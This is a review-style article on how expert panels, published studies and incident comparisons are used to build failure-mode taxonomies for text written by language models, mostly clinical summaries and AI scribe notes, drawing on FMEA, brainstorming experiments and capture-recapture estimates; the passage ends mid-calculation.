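# Failure-mode taxonomies for text written by language models: how expert panels and published reports are used to build them

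## What a failure-mode taxonomy is and where the method comes from

A failure-mode taxonomy is an organised list of the ways a text can be wrong or inadequate, with a definition for each. Researchers compile these lists to check text written by large language models (LLMs). Most of the worked examples come from medicine, where a model may draft the discharge summary that tells a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. Suppose a summary correctly reports the operation, the new tablets and the follow-up appointment but omits the penicillin allergy in the patient's record. The failure mode is the omission, which a reader can recognise by checking the summary against the record. The root cause is the reason it happened, perhaps that the hospital's software never passed the allergy page to the model. The effect is what follows, such as a prescription for amoxicillin, which is a penicillin,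 and an allergic reaction.

An omission leaves out relevant information that the source contains. Unsupported content, which many authors call a hallucination, is a statement that the source does not support. The same failure mode can have different causes and effects. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had emergency doctors check 100 summaries by GPT-4, a model from 2023. The most common unsupported content, with 15 cases, was a guess that filled a gap where identifying details had been removed from the source note. A working hospital's notes have no such gaps, so this cause was specific to the experiment, although unsupported content with another cause would look the same. A senior physician also scored every error's potential for harm from 0 to 7. Hallucinations averaged 0.42, but one scored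 6 because the summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine.

### Why a list comes before a count

Reviewers must decide what one error is before they can count errors. In *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (NLG is natural language generation), van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) define text errors as "countable instances of things that went wrong", as identified from the generated text. They warn that reviewers' goals and expectations can lead them to overlook whole kinds of error. For example, a reviewer who expects invented diagnoses may well fail to notice that an allergy has been left out. The doctors in the study by Williams and colleagues were less likely to miss such errors because they checked each of ten parts of a visit, including allergies, for inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions.

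Overall quality scores do not show what is wrong with a text. For *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) had eight clinicians rate 292 pairs of summaries on five-point scales. The generated summaries had a median completeness score of 4.5, against 5 for those by physicians, but the scores do not show what was missing. To find out, the researchers reviewed the generated summaries that scored 2 or less for completeness and made a small list of the types of omission after the fact, such as medication and medical history.

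Comparing studies is harder still. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial AI scribes, products that turn a recorded or transcribed consultation into a clinical note. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors they confirmed, compared with 54 to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. The products may differ, but the studies also counted errors differently. Fox and colleagues measured how much this can matter by giving the same reviewing model the same 1,295 candidate errors twice. It confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Because the candidates were identical, a shared list of error types would not have closed this gap. A list also needs a rule for how sure a reviewer must be, and how much an error must matter, before it counts.

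Error counts also depend on how each failure is defined. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (2026), raters marked a summary as hallucinating when it called a patient's circulation stable, because the model had inferred this from the vital signs and nobody had said it on the phone. The raters did not report the inference as inaccurate. A reviewer whose definition required a contradiction with the source would not have counted it. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (2026), an evaluation from newborn intensive care, uses separate categories for unsupported assertions and contradictions.

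The nearest thing to a test of what a shared list does comes from two studies of consultation notes. In the first, *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), clinicians marked incorrect statements and omissions without any common list of what the note should contain. They found almost four omissions per note even in notes that humans had written. When the lead clinician rechecked two of the human notes in which they had marked incorrect statements, one contained the errors and the other was fine. In the second, Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022), in *Consultation Checklists*, gave three clinicians an itemised list of everything said in each consultation. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which independent reviewers assign the same failures to the same text. The measure here was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement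 and 0 for what chance would produce, and the researchers applied it to error counts:

| Type of error | No shared list | Shared checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 0.374 | 0.969 |
| Incorrect statements | 0.541 | 0.726 |

This is a large increase, though Savkov and colleagues caution that the studies used different notes and different numbers of reviewers. Agreement on totals also overstates how well their clinicians agreed on individual items, where agreement was only 0.739 on what was missing and 0.672 on what was incorrect. The checklist listed the facts of one consultation, whereas a taxonomy lists kinds of failure, so the result supports the case for taxonomies only by analogy.

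Few definitions of failure are shared across studies. *Advancing Knowledge in Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of generated clinical summaries. Sixteen analysed failures, and their definitions and methods "varied widely". Only one study explicitly analysed the risk to patients.

### From weapons to hospital wards

Decades earlier, engineers facing the same problem developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a procedure for listing possible failures in advance and scoring their risk. A variant called FMECA adds an explicit ranking of the failures by criticality. The US military set out the procedure in a 1949 document. NASA's contractors were using versions of it by the early 1960s, and car makers took it up in the 1970s.

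The engineer goes through a design part by part and asks how each part could fail. For a rubber sealing ring in an aircraft's brakes, the failure mode might be a leak from one hydraulic channel into another. The cause could be damage during assembly, and the effect could be that the left wheel does not brake on landing. The failure mode, cause and effect each have their own column on the worksheet.

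Hospitals have used FMEA since the early 1990s, as Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) report in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, and bodies such as the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, have endorsed it. Hospitals apply it to the steps of a care process instead of the parts of a machine. It is difficult to judge how widely they use it. Goodrum and Varkey (2017), in *Prevention is better*, complained that health care still relied on analysing accidents after they had happened. Färlin-Helin, Suominen and Tuominen (2025) reviewed its use in hospital care for children and adolescents in *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*. They searched the literature since 1999 and included 18 papers, but hospitals probably run many more analyses than they publish.

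The standard procedure has five steps. The organisers define the topic, usually a high-risk process, and assemble a team from several professions. The team draws the process as a flowchart. It then lists what can fail at each stage of the process, with causes and effects, and scores the failures. Finally, it recommends action against the worst failures.

*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes how a team of seven at an English cancer centre applied the method to radiotherapy for lung cancer. One member, a physicist, drew the process map and drafted 34 failure modes. The others scored these individually and suggested additions. In a two-hour meeting, the team removed two entries and added four, leaving 36. The exercise took about 30 hours of staff time. One row of the worksheet, paraphrased, lists a failure (a member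 of staff overrides a failed dose check), its effect (the patient gets the wrong dose) and its cause (human error). The physicist's draft saved time, but it meant colleagues started from one person's idea of what could go wrong.

### When the object is a text

An FMEA team can work through a machine part by part or a care process step by step. A text has less structure to follow. The headings of a discharge summary help, but a dosing error can appear under any of several headings, or under none if the dose was left out.

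A failure in a care process is over before most people could have seen it. An error in a summary is easier to study because it stays on the page, where any number of reviewers can examine it independently. However, the output alone does not reliably show how the error came about. For that reason, and so that they can compare systems of different kinds, van Miltenburg and colleagues base their categories only on the text itself, not on the process that produced it.

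Omissions are hard to mark because there is no text to point to. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion paper to the scribe audit, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in clinical notes and tested whether a second model, acting as judge, scored the damaged note below the intact one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error added or altered content, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Detection improved partially when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each in the note. Physicians may not share this weakness, though they too need the source beside them. In an earlier planted-error study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

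Evaluators also have to decide which source to check a text against. Van Miltenburg and colleagues give the example of a player who scores three goals in a match when the data record only one. A system that writes "one goal" reports the data correctly but is wrong about what happened in the match. Clinicians' own notes are also an unreliable standard. Fox and colleagues checked 98 of them against transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

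The purpose of the text matters as much. Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, studied letters that explain to cancer patients what a board of specialists has recommended. Such a letter has to explain what a biomarker is, although the board's own protocol does not, so existing error schemes would count the explanation as a hallucination. Pakull and colleagues therefore wrote their own scheme, in which a missing explanation is an omission. A list made for letters between doctors does not fit letters for patients without changes, and there is even less reason to assume that medical lists fit legal or news text.

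### The risk priority number

FMEA teams usually score every failure from 1 to 10 on each of three scales. Severity (S) is how serious the effect could be and occurrence (O) is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detectability (D) runs the opposite way from what its name suggests: as *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* spells out, a higher score means a *lower* chance of detection. An omitted allergy would score high here, because a fluent summary gives the next doctor no hint that anything is missing. The product of the three is the risk priority number (RPN):

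RPN = S × O × D

The risk priority number runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team deals with the failures that have the highest numbers first. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026), which adapted FMECA to generated discharge summaries, uses five-point scales for the same three scores.

Multiplying the scores is a problem because they are ordinal, so they give an order but not distances. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Shebl and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two failures. One scores 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detectability, and the other scores 8, 3 and 8, so both products are 192. Raising severity by one point brings the first to 4 × 8 × 8 = 256, a rise of 64, and the second to 9 × 3 × 8 = 216, a rise of 24. An extra point of severity always adds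 the product of occurrence and detectability, so its weight depends on two scores that have nothing to do with how badly the patient is hurt. The scale also has gaps, since only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and the next value below 1,000 is 900.

The radiotherapy worksheet suggests that an RPN ranking may be a poor guide even for deciding where to start. The top entry by RPN is a decision to coach a patient's breathing when there was no need, with a severity of 5 and an RPN of 400. Treating the wrong patient has a severity of 10, but the team thought it rare and easy to detect, so its RPN is 40 and it is not in the top ten. When Gilmore and Rowbottom ranked by severity first, it was among the first four. The scores were also unreliable, since team members' individual scores had differed by more than five points on at least one scale for half of the 34 drafted failure modes.

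All of this concerns the ranking. The same 36 failure modes are on the worksheet whichever way the team sorts them, and anyone who wants to check generated text can take over the listing and leave the multiplication behind. What then matters most is coverage, the share of the failures that can occur, or that someone has reported, for which the list has a place. For generated text, the compiling procedure comes down to five steps:

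1. Independent listing: each member of an expert panel writes down failures alone, before seeing anyone else's list.
2. Literature search: the compilers add failures that published studies and reports describe.
3. Removal of causes: they strike out entries that name a reason, such as a missing source document, and keep what a reader can recognise in the text.
4. Merging, or consolidation: they combine duplicates and settle the names, definitions and level of detail.
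5. Trial on texts: reviewers apply the list separately to the same generated texts, and the compilers revise the entries on which they disagree.

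## Expert panels that have listed failures of generated text

### Listing together and listing alone

The closest published match to these five steps comes from the Geneva University Hospitals, where Bednarczyk and colleagues adapted FMECA to model-written discharge summaries. An interdisciplinary panel of eight people used a literature review and brainstorming to compile a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in several categories. In their abstract, Bednarczyk and colleagues do not name the modes, give the panel members' professions, explain how the brainstorming ran or state what the panel did with suggestions that named a cause.

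In brainstorming, people usually call out ideas in a shared session, although some organisers begin with a silent round in which everyone writes alone. In a shared session, the second person to think of a missing allergy has no reason to mention it, so whoever compiles the list doesn't learn that two people thought of it. People may also follow the first speaker's line of thought, much as the radiotherapy team in England started from one physicist's draft.

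A panel on this subject has little literature to draw on. In the scoping review *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, only six of the studies (20%) included any analysis of failures. The reviewers also suspected that failures depend on the task, which would narrow the usable literature further. The failure analyses in the 2026 review by Bednarczyk concentrated on inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations, a much less detailed breakdown than a list of 14 failures.

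The Geneva team tried its list on 36 summaries that GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had written from the real records of four patients. Reviewers marked the summaries independently in two rounds and agreed more in the second. They also rated the list on an adapted System Usability Scale, a standard ease-of-use questionnaire, and gave it a mean of 79.2 out of 100. This score suggests that the list is easy to use, but it is weak evidence about coverage, because a missing entry doesn't make the list harder to use.

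Bednarczyk and colleagues collected structured feedback on content validity, or whether the list contains the right things. The reviewers had worked with summaries for four patients, an average of nine per patient, so the texts probably varied more in wording than in medical content. Four patients can include few special cases, such as a newborn whose weight-based doses can go wrong in ways that an adult's tablets cannot.

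*Implementing Generative AI in Radiation Oncology*, a 2025 conference poster by Faught, Klages and colleagues, examined a planned tool in which a model would answer the physics group's policy questions, using the department's own procedures and the guidance documents of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. Faught and colleagues asked six medical physicists at Ohio State University to list the tool's failure modes, then recorded how many of the six had independently identified each one.

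The lists contained 22 distinct failure modes. Only one, "a limited ability to handle updates to policy or procedures", was named by all six physicists. Ten others were named by at least two physicists, and the remaining 11 by only one.

The six physicists listed an average of roughly 6 to 11 modes each. One mode has six mentions, ten have between two and five, and eleven have one, for a total of 37 to 67 mentions. Although the physicists were specialists thinking about a tool for their own department, on average each listed at most about half of the 22 pooled modes. Removing one physicist at random would have shortened the list by about two modes on average.

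The risk scores suggest that some of the modes only one physicist thought of were not trivial. The physicists independently scored each mode on the pooled list for occurrence, severity and lack of detectability, and Faught and colleagues averaged the scores and calculated the RPN. Fourteen of the 22 modes reached 125, the level at which the association's guidance recommends more attention (a failure that scores 5 on all three scales has an RPN of exactly 125). Since more than one physicist named only 11 of the modes, at least three of the 14 were each named by a single physicist.

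All of these counts depend on how Faught and colleagues merged the lists, and they do not describe how they did it. If one physicist wrote "outdated advice" and another wrote "quotes the old protocol", somebody had to decide whether those were one failure or two. Merging more entries would have given fewer modes and more apparent agreement.

All six physicists named a limited ability to handle updates, but this is a root cause because it describes the system, so it is difficult to use for checking text. The corresponding failure mode would be an answer that follows a superseded policy, which a reader can recognise by comparing the answer with the current policy. The physicists had no particular reason to separate root causes from failure modes, because they were assessing the risks of a tool rather than marking its answers. Faught and colleagues do not name the other 21 modes in their abstract,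 so it is unclear how many would need similar rewording.

### Experts who tried out their own lists

Hose, Handley and colleagues classified errors from generative AI in health care more broadly in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, published in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in 2025. Their system has two stages, input and output, with specific error types under each. An input error, such as a badly recorded conversation, would usually be the root cause of any errors that follow in the text, so only the output half can serve directly as a list of failure modes.

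Five of the seven authors provided the expert input, all of them from the MedStar Health Research Institute in Washington. The abstract and the notes on the authors' contributions do not reveal whether the five wrote separate lists, and they do not name the error types apart from omission. Hose and colleagues then applied the system to a patient-facing chatbot application and to an AI scribe in simulated visits:

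| | Answers to patients | Scribe notes |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 27 medical queries | 11 simulated visits |
| Errors found | 45 | 66 |
| Omissions | 42% | 83% |
| Low clinical significance | 50% | 55% |
| Moderate clinical significance | 25% | 45% |
| High clinical significance | 25% | none |

Hose and colleagues either rounded the significance figures for the chatbot answers loosely or rated fewer than 45 errors, because neither half nor a quarter of 45 is a whole number. Either way, the scribe made six errors per visit, mostly omissions and none of high significance. The chatbot application made fewer than two errors per query, but about a quarter of them were serious.

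Omission was the most common type of failure in both trials, though it probably meant something slightly different in each. A scribe's omission is something said during the visit but left out of the note, so a reviewer can check for it against the conversation. An answer to a patient's question has no such source, so an omission is something a competent clinician would have included, such as a warning to go to hospital if the pain spreads. Clinicians can reasonably disagree about what the answer should include.

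The scribe trial also shows the limits of a broad category. About 55 of the 66 errors were omissions, a label that covers both missing drug doses and missing remarks about the patient's holiday. A developer who wants to improve the scribe would need to know which of these it was leaving out.

One weakness of the trials as a test of the classification is that three of the five experts who shaped the system also analysed errors in the trials, and a fourth designed the chatbot study. Two other colleagues took part in the analysis, but people who have just settled on a set of error types are likely to look for those types. Hose and colleagues reasonably conclude that the system is useful for categorising output errors, and they call it preliminary. The results they summarise do not test the half of the system that covers inputs.

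Some groups don't try to list every failure. For the pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, researchers worked with their institution's AI Oversight Committee on a survey about the four problems they considered most relevant to patient safety: accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias in the draft's language. They drew on an older questionnaire for rating doctors' notes and on known weaknesses of language models. Every physician in the pilot agreed to assess a sample of the AI scribe's drafts from their own clinics. To keep the burden low, the researchers asked for ten draft notes on two different days within three weeks.

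A doctor can answer only about four questions between patients, and these doctors had the advantage of having been present for the conversation. The survey also separates accidental inclusions from hallucinations. Accidental inclusions are presumably things that somebody did say but that do not belong in the note, such as small talk about a neighbour's illness. A list with only "unsupported content" would not cover that error, because the conversation does support it.

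MedFailBench, a set of test cases for medical AI, has an even smaller group of experts behind it. Ozkan (2026), in *MedFailBench*, a specialist in internal medicine at a state hospital in Istanbul, wrote the categories and reviewed all the cases alone. Each of the 44 cases has an invented clinical prompt, an answer to it and Ozkan's description of what is wrong with the answer. The prompts deliberately leave out facts such as vital signs or laboratory values, and a safe system should notice the gap before it recommends anything. Ozkan scores every case for severity from 1 to 5 and sorts the failures by "safety gate", of which there are six:

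- **Missed urgent escalation:** the answer fails to preserve the need for urgent evaluation.
- **Unsafe remote dosing:** it implies a change of medication although necessary facts are missing.
- **Unsafe discharge reassurance:** it reassures the patient despite unresolved warning signs.
- **Evidence fabrication or overclaim:** it invents support or overstates the evidence.
- **Unsafe protocol execution detail:** it turns general guidance into operational steps.
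- **Source support gap:** it has a problem with its sources that needs explicit checking.

Most of these gates are more informative than "omission" or "inaccuracy". A doctor who reads "unsafe discharge reassurance" knows roughly what happened and why it matters. However, the gates overlap. Telling a patient with crushing chest pain to rest at home reassures them despite a warning sign and also misses the need for urgent care. Ozkan's rule is to use the gate for the primary reason for review, but two doctors could easily disagree about which reason is primary. The boundary between fabricated evidence and a source support gap also looks unclear.

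A second reader would soon expose such problems. Ozkan has not yet measured agreement between readers, lists this as a limitation and plans to add another clinician. Ozkan also does not explain where the six gates came from. The fit between cases and gates is poor evidence for the gates, because Ozkan designed each prompt to test a particular boundary, such as medication safety or discharge reassurance, and these boundaries closely match the gates. Even so, four of the 44 cases still lack a gate, which Ozkan describes as unfinished labelling. The most common gate is missed urgent escalation, with 16 of the 40 labelled cases, but because Ozkan chose what the prompts would test, this count does not show how often models make the mistake.

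### A panel that produced scores

The most fully described of these panels wrote a questionnaire, the PDSQI-9, for rating generated summaries of patients' records, rather than a list of failures. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel had nine members in Wisconsin and Colorado: three physicians who were also clinical informaticists, two software developers, two data scientists, a quality improvement specialist and a computational linguist. Four of the nine, including both developers, worked at Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software.

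Croxford and colleagues call their method semi-Delphi. In a Delphi study, experts usually answer questions separately and anonymously over several rounds, and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. The Wisconsin panel kept the rounds and the search for consensus, but Croxford and colleagues do not mention anonymous answers. There were three rounds:

1. The panel reviewed the literature and chose an existing questionnaire for doctors' notes, the PDQI-9, as its starting point. It identified areas in which language models do badly, such as hallucinations, omissions and relevance, and matched them to the old attributes where it could. It dropped two attributes, Up-to-Date and Consistent, because it thought that others covered them. It added one for stigmatising language and one for citations that link each fact to the original note.
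2. The members refined the definition of each attribute and wrote scoring instructions.
3. Three senior physicians tried out the questionnaire, and the panel settled their disagreements. This continued until all three accepted the definitions and instructions.

The three testers were the panel's own three physicians. They had helped write the definitions, so their final agreement does not show that an outsider would read them the same way. Croxford and colleagues later tested this with seven other physicians, who completed 779 evaluations after training by the same three. The intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency on which 1 is perfect, was 0.867. That figure applies to the average of several raters' scores, and a single rater would be less reliable.

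The panel started with failures but settled on qualities to score. It put omission under Thorough, which rates whether the summary covers "all pertinent patient issues", and fabrication under Accurate. The other seven attributes are Cited, Useful, Organized, Comprehensible, Succinct, Synthesized and Stigmatizing. This design is sensible for comparing two systems or tracking one over time, but the scores, like the completeness ratings Mehri and colleagues collected, do not show what a summary left out.

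The physicians gave lower thoroughness scores to summaries of longer source notes (correlation with length −0.31), and their scores also differed more from each other (0.26). Perhaps models leave more out when there is more to summarise, and physicians then find it harder to agree on how much that matters. The scores don't record which omissions the physicians disagreed about.

Someone compiling a taxonomy can still use such a questionnaire by restating each attribute as a failure. "Cited" becomes a missing or inappropriate citation, and "Succinct" becomes needless repetition. Readers can point to both failures in the text, and a panel of clinicians concerned about drug doses might well overlook them.

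### Finding failures by trying the model

Experts can also find failures by testing a model themselves. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes a workshop of clinicians, computer scientists, engineers and industry leaders, who ranged from graduate students to late-career professors. Each team had at least one physician and one person with a technical background. The teams wrote prompts like those they might use in health care, including requests to answer clinical questions, summarise text and calculate risk scores. The organisers supplied invented medical notes and told participants not to use artificial attacks that would never occur in a clinic.

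A team that finds a failure this way has a text that contains it. Having an actual answer to describe makes it harder for an entry like "limited ability to handle updates" to get onto the list. But a workshop can collect only the failures that one set of models produces on one set of prompts. If a model swaps the left and right kidney in one summary out of a thousand, a team that tries fifty prompts has about a 5% chance of seeing the error. A surgeon writing a list from memory might put it first. The two methods should therefore catch partly different failures, and a compiler with enough time would use both.

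### Workable, but not known to be complete

Panels of five to nine people have produced usable lists and questionnaires, and people in Geneva and Washington then applied them to generated texts. This is good evidence that the procedure is workable, at least in hospitals with interested staff, but much weaker evidence that any of the lists is complete. It would help to know how many errors reviewers found but could not place under any entry, but neither Bednarczyk and colleagues nor Hose and colleagues give this number in their abstracts. Even a count of zero would not show that a list is complete, because reviewers who work from a list tend to look for what is on it.

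Agreement within a panel does not show that its list of failures is complete. Six people from the same department share the same training and procedures, so they probably overlook the same failures.

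## How much a panel misses: experiments, second panels and incident records

A panel cannot count the failures that none of its members thought of. An outsider can estimate the number, at least roughly, if a second panel has done the same task or if someone has kept a record of what later went wrong. Hospitals have supplied both kinds of evidence. Psychologists have spent longer studying the narrower question of whether people think of more items when they make lists alone or when they talk as a group.

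### Listing aloud

Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. The first test, a year later, compared groups of four who talked with "nominal groups", in which four people work separately and the experimenter pools their ideas, counting each distinct idea once. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many ideas. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) collected 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the four that found no difference had all used groups of two.

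Diehl and Stroebe wanted to know why. They first tested free riding, the temptation to leave the work to others when nobody will know who contributed what. They gave 48 boys at a high school in Tübingen a quarter of an hour to suggest how relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers" could improve. Some boys talked in groups of four and others sat alone. Some expected the researchers to assess each boy's own output, and others expected them to look only at the total for four. These are the average numbers of different ideas per four boys:

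| | Individual assessment | Group total only |
|---|---|---|
| Four talking together | 32.3 | 23.7 |
| Four working alone, ideas pooled | 84.3 | 64.7 |

Boys who expected individual assessment produced more ideas, so free riding probably played a part, but a minor one. The type of session accounted for 83% of the variation in the number of ideas, and the type of assessment for 8%. Under individual assessment, four boys working alone also produced more good ideas by the researchers' standard, an average of 13.3 against 3.0 for four boys talking.

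Diehl and Stroebe next tested whether fear of judgement explained the gap between group and solitary sessions. Students who worked alone but believed that judges were rating them through a one-way mirror had far fewer ideas. On the question of how to improve life in the suburbs, the average fell from 62.7 to 31.3. If groups had already been suffering from this fear, adding it to both kinds of session should have narrowed the gap, but the gap did not shrink significantly.

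The remaining explanation was waiting one's turn, which psychologists call production blocking. Sixty students, again in groups of four, suggested ways to reduce unemployment. In three of the five conditions, each student sat in a separate room with a microphone and four lights, one for each member of the group. Whenever somebody spoke, that person's light came on in all the rooms. Some students had to stay silent until it went out, and others were told to ignore it.

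| Condition | Different ideas per four students |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 106.0 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | 102.7 |
| Talking together | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, waiting, unable to hear the others | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, waiting, able to hear the others | 37.7 |

Waiting alone halved the output, even for students who did not hear the others. The groups who talked together filled only 73% of their 15 minutes, so a shortage of time does not explain the drop. Diehl and Stroebe suspected that people can hold only a few ideas in mind while they wait, and that this stops them from forming new ones.

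Each average in these two tables rests on only three groups of four, so the exact figures are uncertain, though the direction agrees with most of the earlier experiments. The cause is more disputed. A later meta-analysis confirmed that talking groups do worse in both quantity and quality, with larger losses in larger groups, when an experimenter was in the room and when people spoke their ideas into a recorder instead of writing them down. It argued that social causes such as fear of judgement explained this pattern much better than waiting for a turn did. A reply in the same issue of the journal objected that meta-analysis was a poor tool for a small set of experiments with such consistent results. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups (2014)*, a review of three decades of this research, still gives waiting as the major cause. Someone organising a panel doesn't need to settle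 this, because people who write their lists alone neither wait for a turn nor have an audience.

### What discussion is good for

According to the same review, seeing other people's ideas can stimulate new ones, and may improve both the number and the quality of ideas once nobody has to wait for a turn. A panel could get some of this benefit by having everyone write alone first, then circulating the pooled list and asking for additions.

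Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *Productivity is not enough*, had groups both list ideas and choose among them. The people who had worked alone again produced more ideas, and more original ones. But people choosing from a set of ideas tend to prefer the feasible ones to the original ones, according to the 2014 review. A panel that trims its list in the same meeting may therefore discard the unusual failures, which are the ones another panel is least likely to supply.

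Discussion seems most useful for revealing that panel members mean different things by the same entry, which they would not learn from listing failures alone. The radiotherapy team described by Gilmore and Rowbottom had disagreed widely over its scores, and when its members met, they found that they had often been imagining different versions of the same failure. In one entry, a planner wrongly overrides the tissue density shown on a scan. The error is small if the override covers a pocket of gas, but large if it makes the software treat a whole lung as solid tissue.

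Diehl and Stroebe advised having people develop ideas alone and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. This is sensible for a failure panel too, but the evidence is indirect. Their participants were schoolboys and students with no special knowledge of the topics, whereas doctors, pharmacists and software developers on a panel can learn from each other. Also, any suggestion about unemployment counts as an idea, but a failure mode has to be something that can actually occur.

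The advantage of working alone may depend on how the organisers phrase the question. Schooler, of the University of Pittsburgh, found in two laboratory experiments that individuals searched more broadly than groups when a problem was open or loosely defined, but that the two did equally well when it was well structured and had a constrained solution. A group might therefore do as well as people working alone if asked what can be wrong with the allergy line of a discharge summary, which is a much less open question than what can be wrong with the whole summary.

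### Two teams, one drug process

The clearest way to test a panel is to have a second panel analyse the same process. In 2009, two teams from two large teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust separately analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics whose levels in the blood need monitoring. Shebl and colleagues later checked the validity of these teams' results. Of the 70 people invited, 14 took part across the two teams. The teams described the process in much the same way, with five main steps from starting the drug to stopping or continuing it. Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

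Ecologists have a way to turn such an overlap into an estimate of what both teams missed. To count the fish in a lake, they net some, mark them and put them back. If a third of a second catch carries marks, the first catch was presumably about a third of all the fish. This is the capture-recapture method. Shebl and colleagues did not publish such an estimate for the two teams, so the following is a rough calculation from the published counts:

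estimated total = 50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If it also found 34% of all the failures there were to find, its own list of 50 implies a total of about 147. The two lists together contain 83 distinct failures (50 + 50 − 17), about 56% of that total, and each list alone contains about a third. Allowing only for chance, the total could be anywhere from about 100 to about 185.

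The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently, that all failures were equally easy to think of, that the same failures could occur in both hospitals, and that whoever compared the lists recognised every match. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly, and some of the resulting errors raise the estimate while others lower it.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Both teams belonged to one trust and probably had similar training, so they would have tended to think of the same failures and miss the same ones. Their lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the number of missed failures look smaller than it is. A failure that neither team could have thought of has no effect on the calculation.

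Missed matches make the estimate too high. With 25 matches instead of 17, the estimated total would be 100, and the pooled list of 75 would cover three-quarters of it. Differences between the hospitals also raise the estimate, because a failure that can happen in only one of them can never be a match.

The total also depends on how finely people divide failures. In the published analyses of radiosurgery that Gilmore and Rowbottom compared, the number of failure modes ranged from 86 to 409, although the treatments were similar. So 147 is not a definitive count of the ways to go wrong with two antibiotics. The share of failures that a panel misses is more informative, but it is also approximate.

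### A second pair of panels

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports another comparison, this time with the researchers' own capture-recapture estimate. They worked with a London service in which pharmacists monitor patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They formed two groups of five, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both groups met on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service's tasks. One group spent two hours answering structured "what if" questions, and the other spent six hours, including lunch, on a version of FMEA for health care.

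The first group found 61 risks and the second found 72. Fewer than half of the risks on either list had even a partial match on the other. Potts and colleagues counted a partial match as half a match and estimated that 190 risks may exist. The two groups used different methods and had different amounts of time, which probably explains some of the difference between their lists.

Matching was a problem here too. When two of the researchers first judged independently which risks matched, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.48 (kappa corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). They then settled their differences by discussion and added a category for partial matches, such as when one group had written "Unaware of patient transport needs" and the other had written about special requirements in general. Applying the same formula to their counts gives about 150 risks if every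 partial match counts in full and about 260 if none does.

Some of the unmatched risks were serious. The FMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the hazards it wanted to analyse further. None of the 12 had a full match on the other list, and seven had no match at all, including recording an incorrect dose and losing track of patients who miss appointments. Yet nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

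This confidence is typical of groups. Researchers quoted in *The Psychologist* suggest that working together gives people "a sense of continuous activity", so they feel productive while the group makes progress, even if they contribute nothing. Participants may also later mistake other people's ideas for their own. A panel's belief that it has found every failure is therefore poor evidence that its list is complete.

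Potts and colleagues could also identify some of the gaps the two groups shared, because they had notes from earlier safety work in the same service. The notes described communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a major problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. The task diagram covered only work under the service's own control, so neither group had a step at which to raise it. The FMEA group discussed how well patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the structure. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinics take blood. If these count as risks of the service, even 190 may be too low.

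A panel on generated text could easily make the same mistake. If it works through a discharge summary section by section, it may never list a contradiction between two sections, such as a drug described as stopped in the account of the hospital stay but continued in the medication list.

### Estimating from several separate lists

With more than two people listing alone, there is another way to estimate what is missing. It comes from the work of the statistician Anne Chao on counting species, and it relies on the entries that few people named. If many entries appear on only one list, there are probably others that appear on none. With m people, S distinct entries, f1 entries that exactly one person named and f2 that exactly two named, the formula is:

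estimated total = S + ((m − 1) / m) × f1² / (2 × f2)

For the six physicists who listed failures of a planned policy adviser for Faught and colleagues, S is 22 and f1 is 11. One of the other 11 modes came from all six, so f2 is at most 10. Faught and colleagues did not make this estimate, but their counts give:

22 + (5/6) × 11² / (2 × 10) ≈ 27

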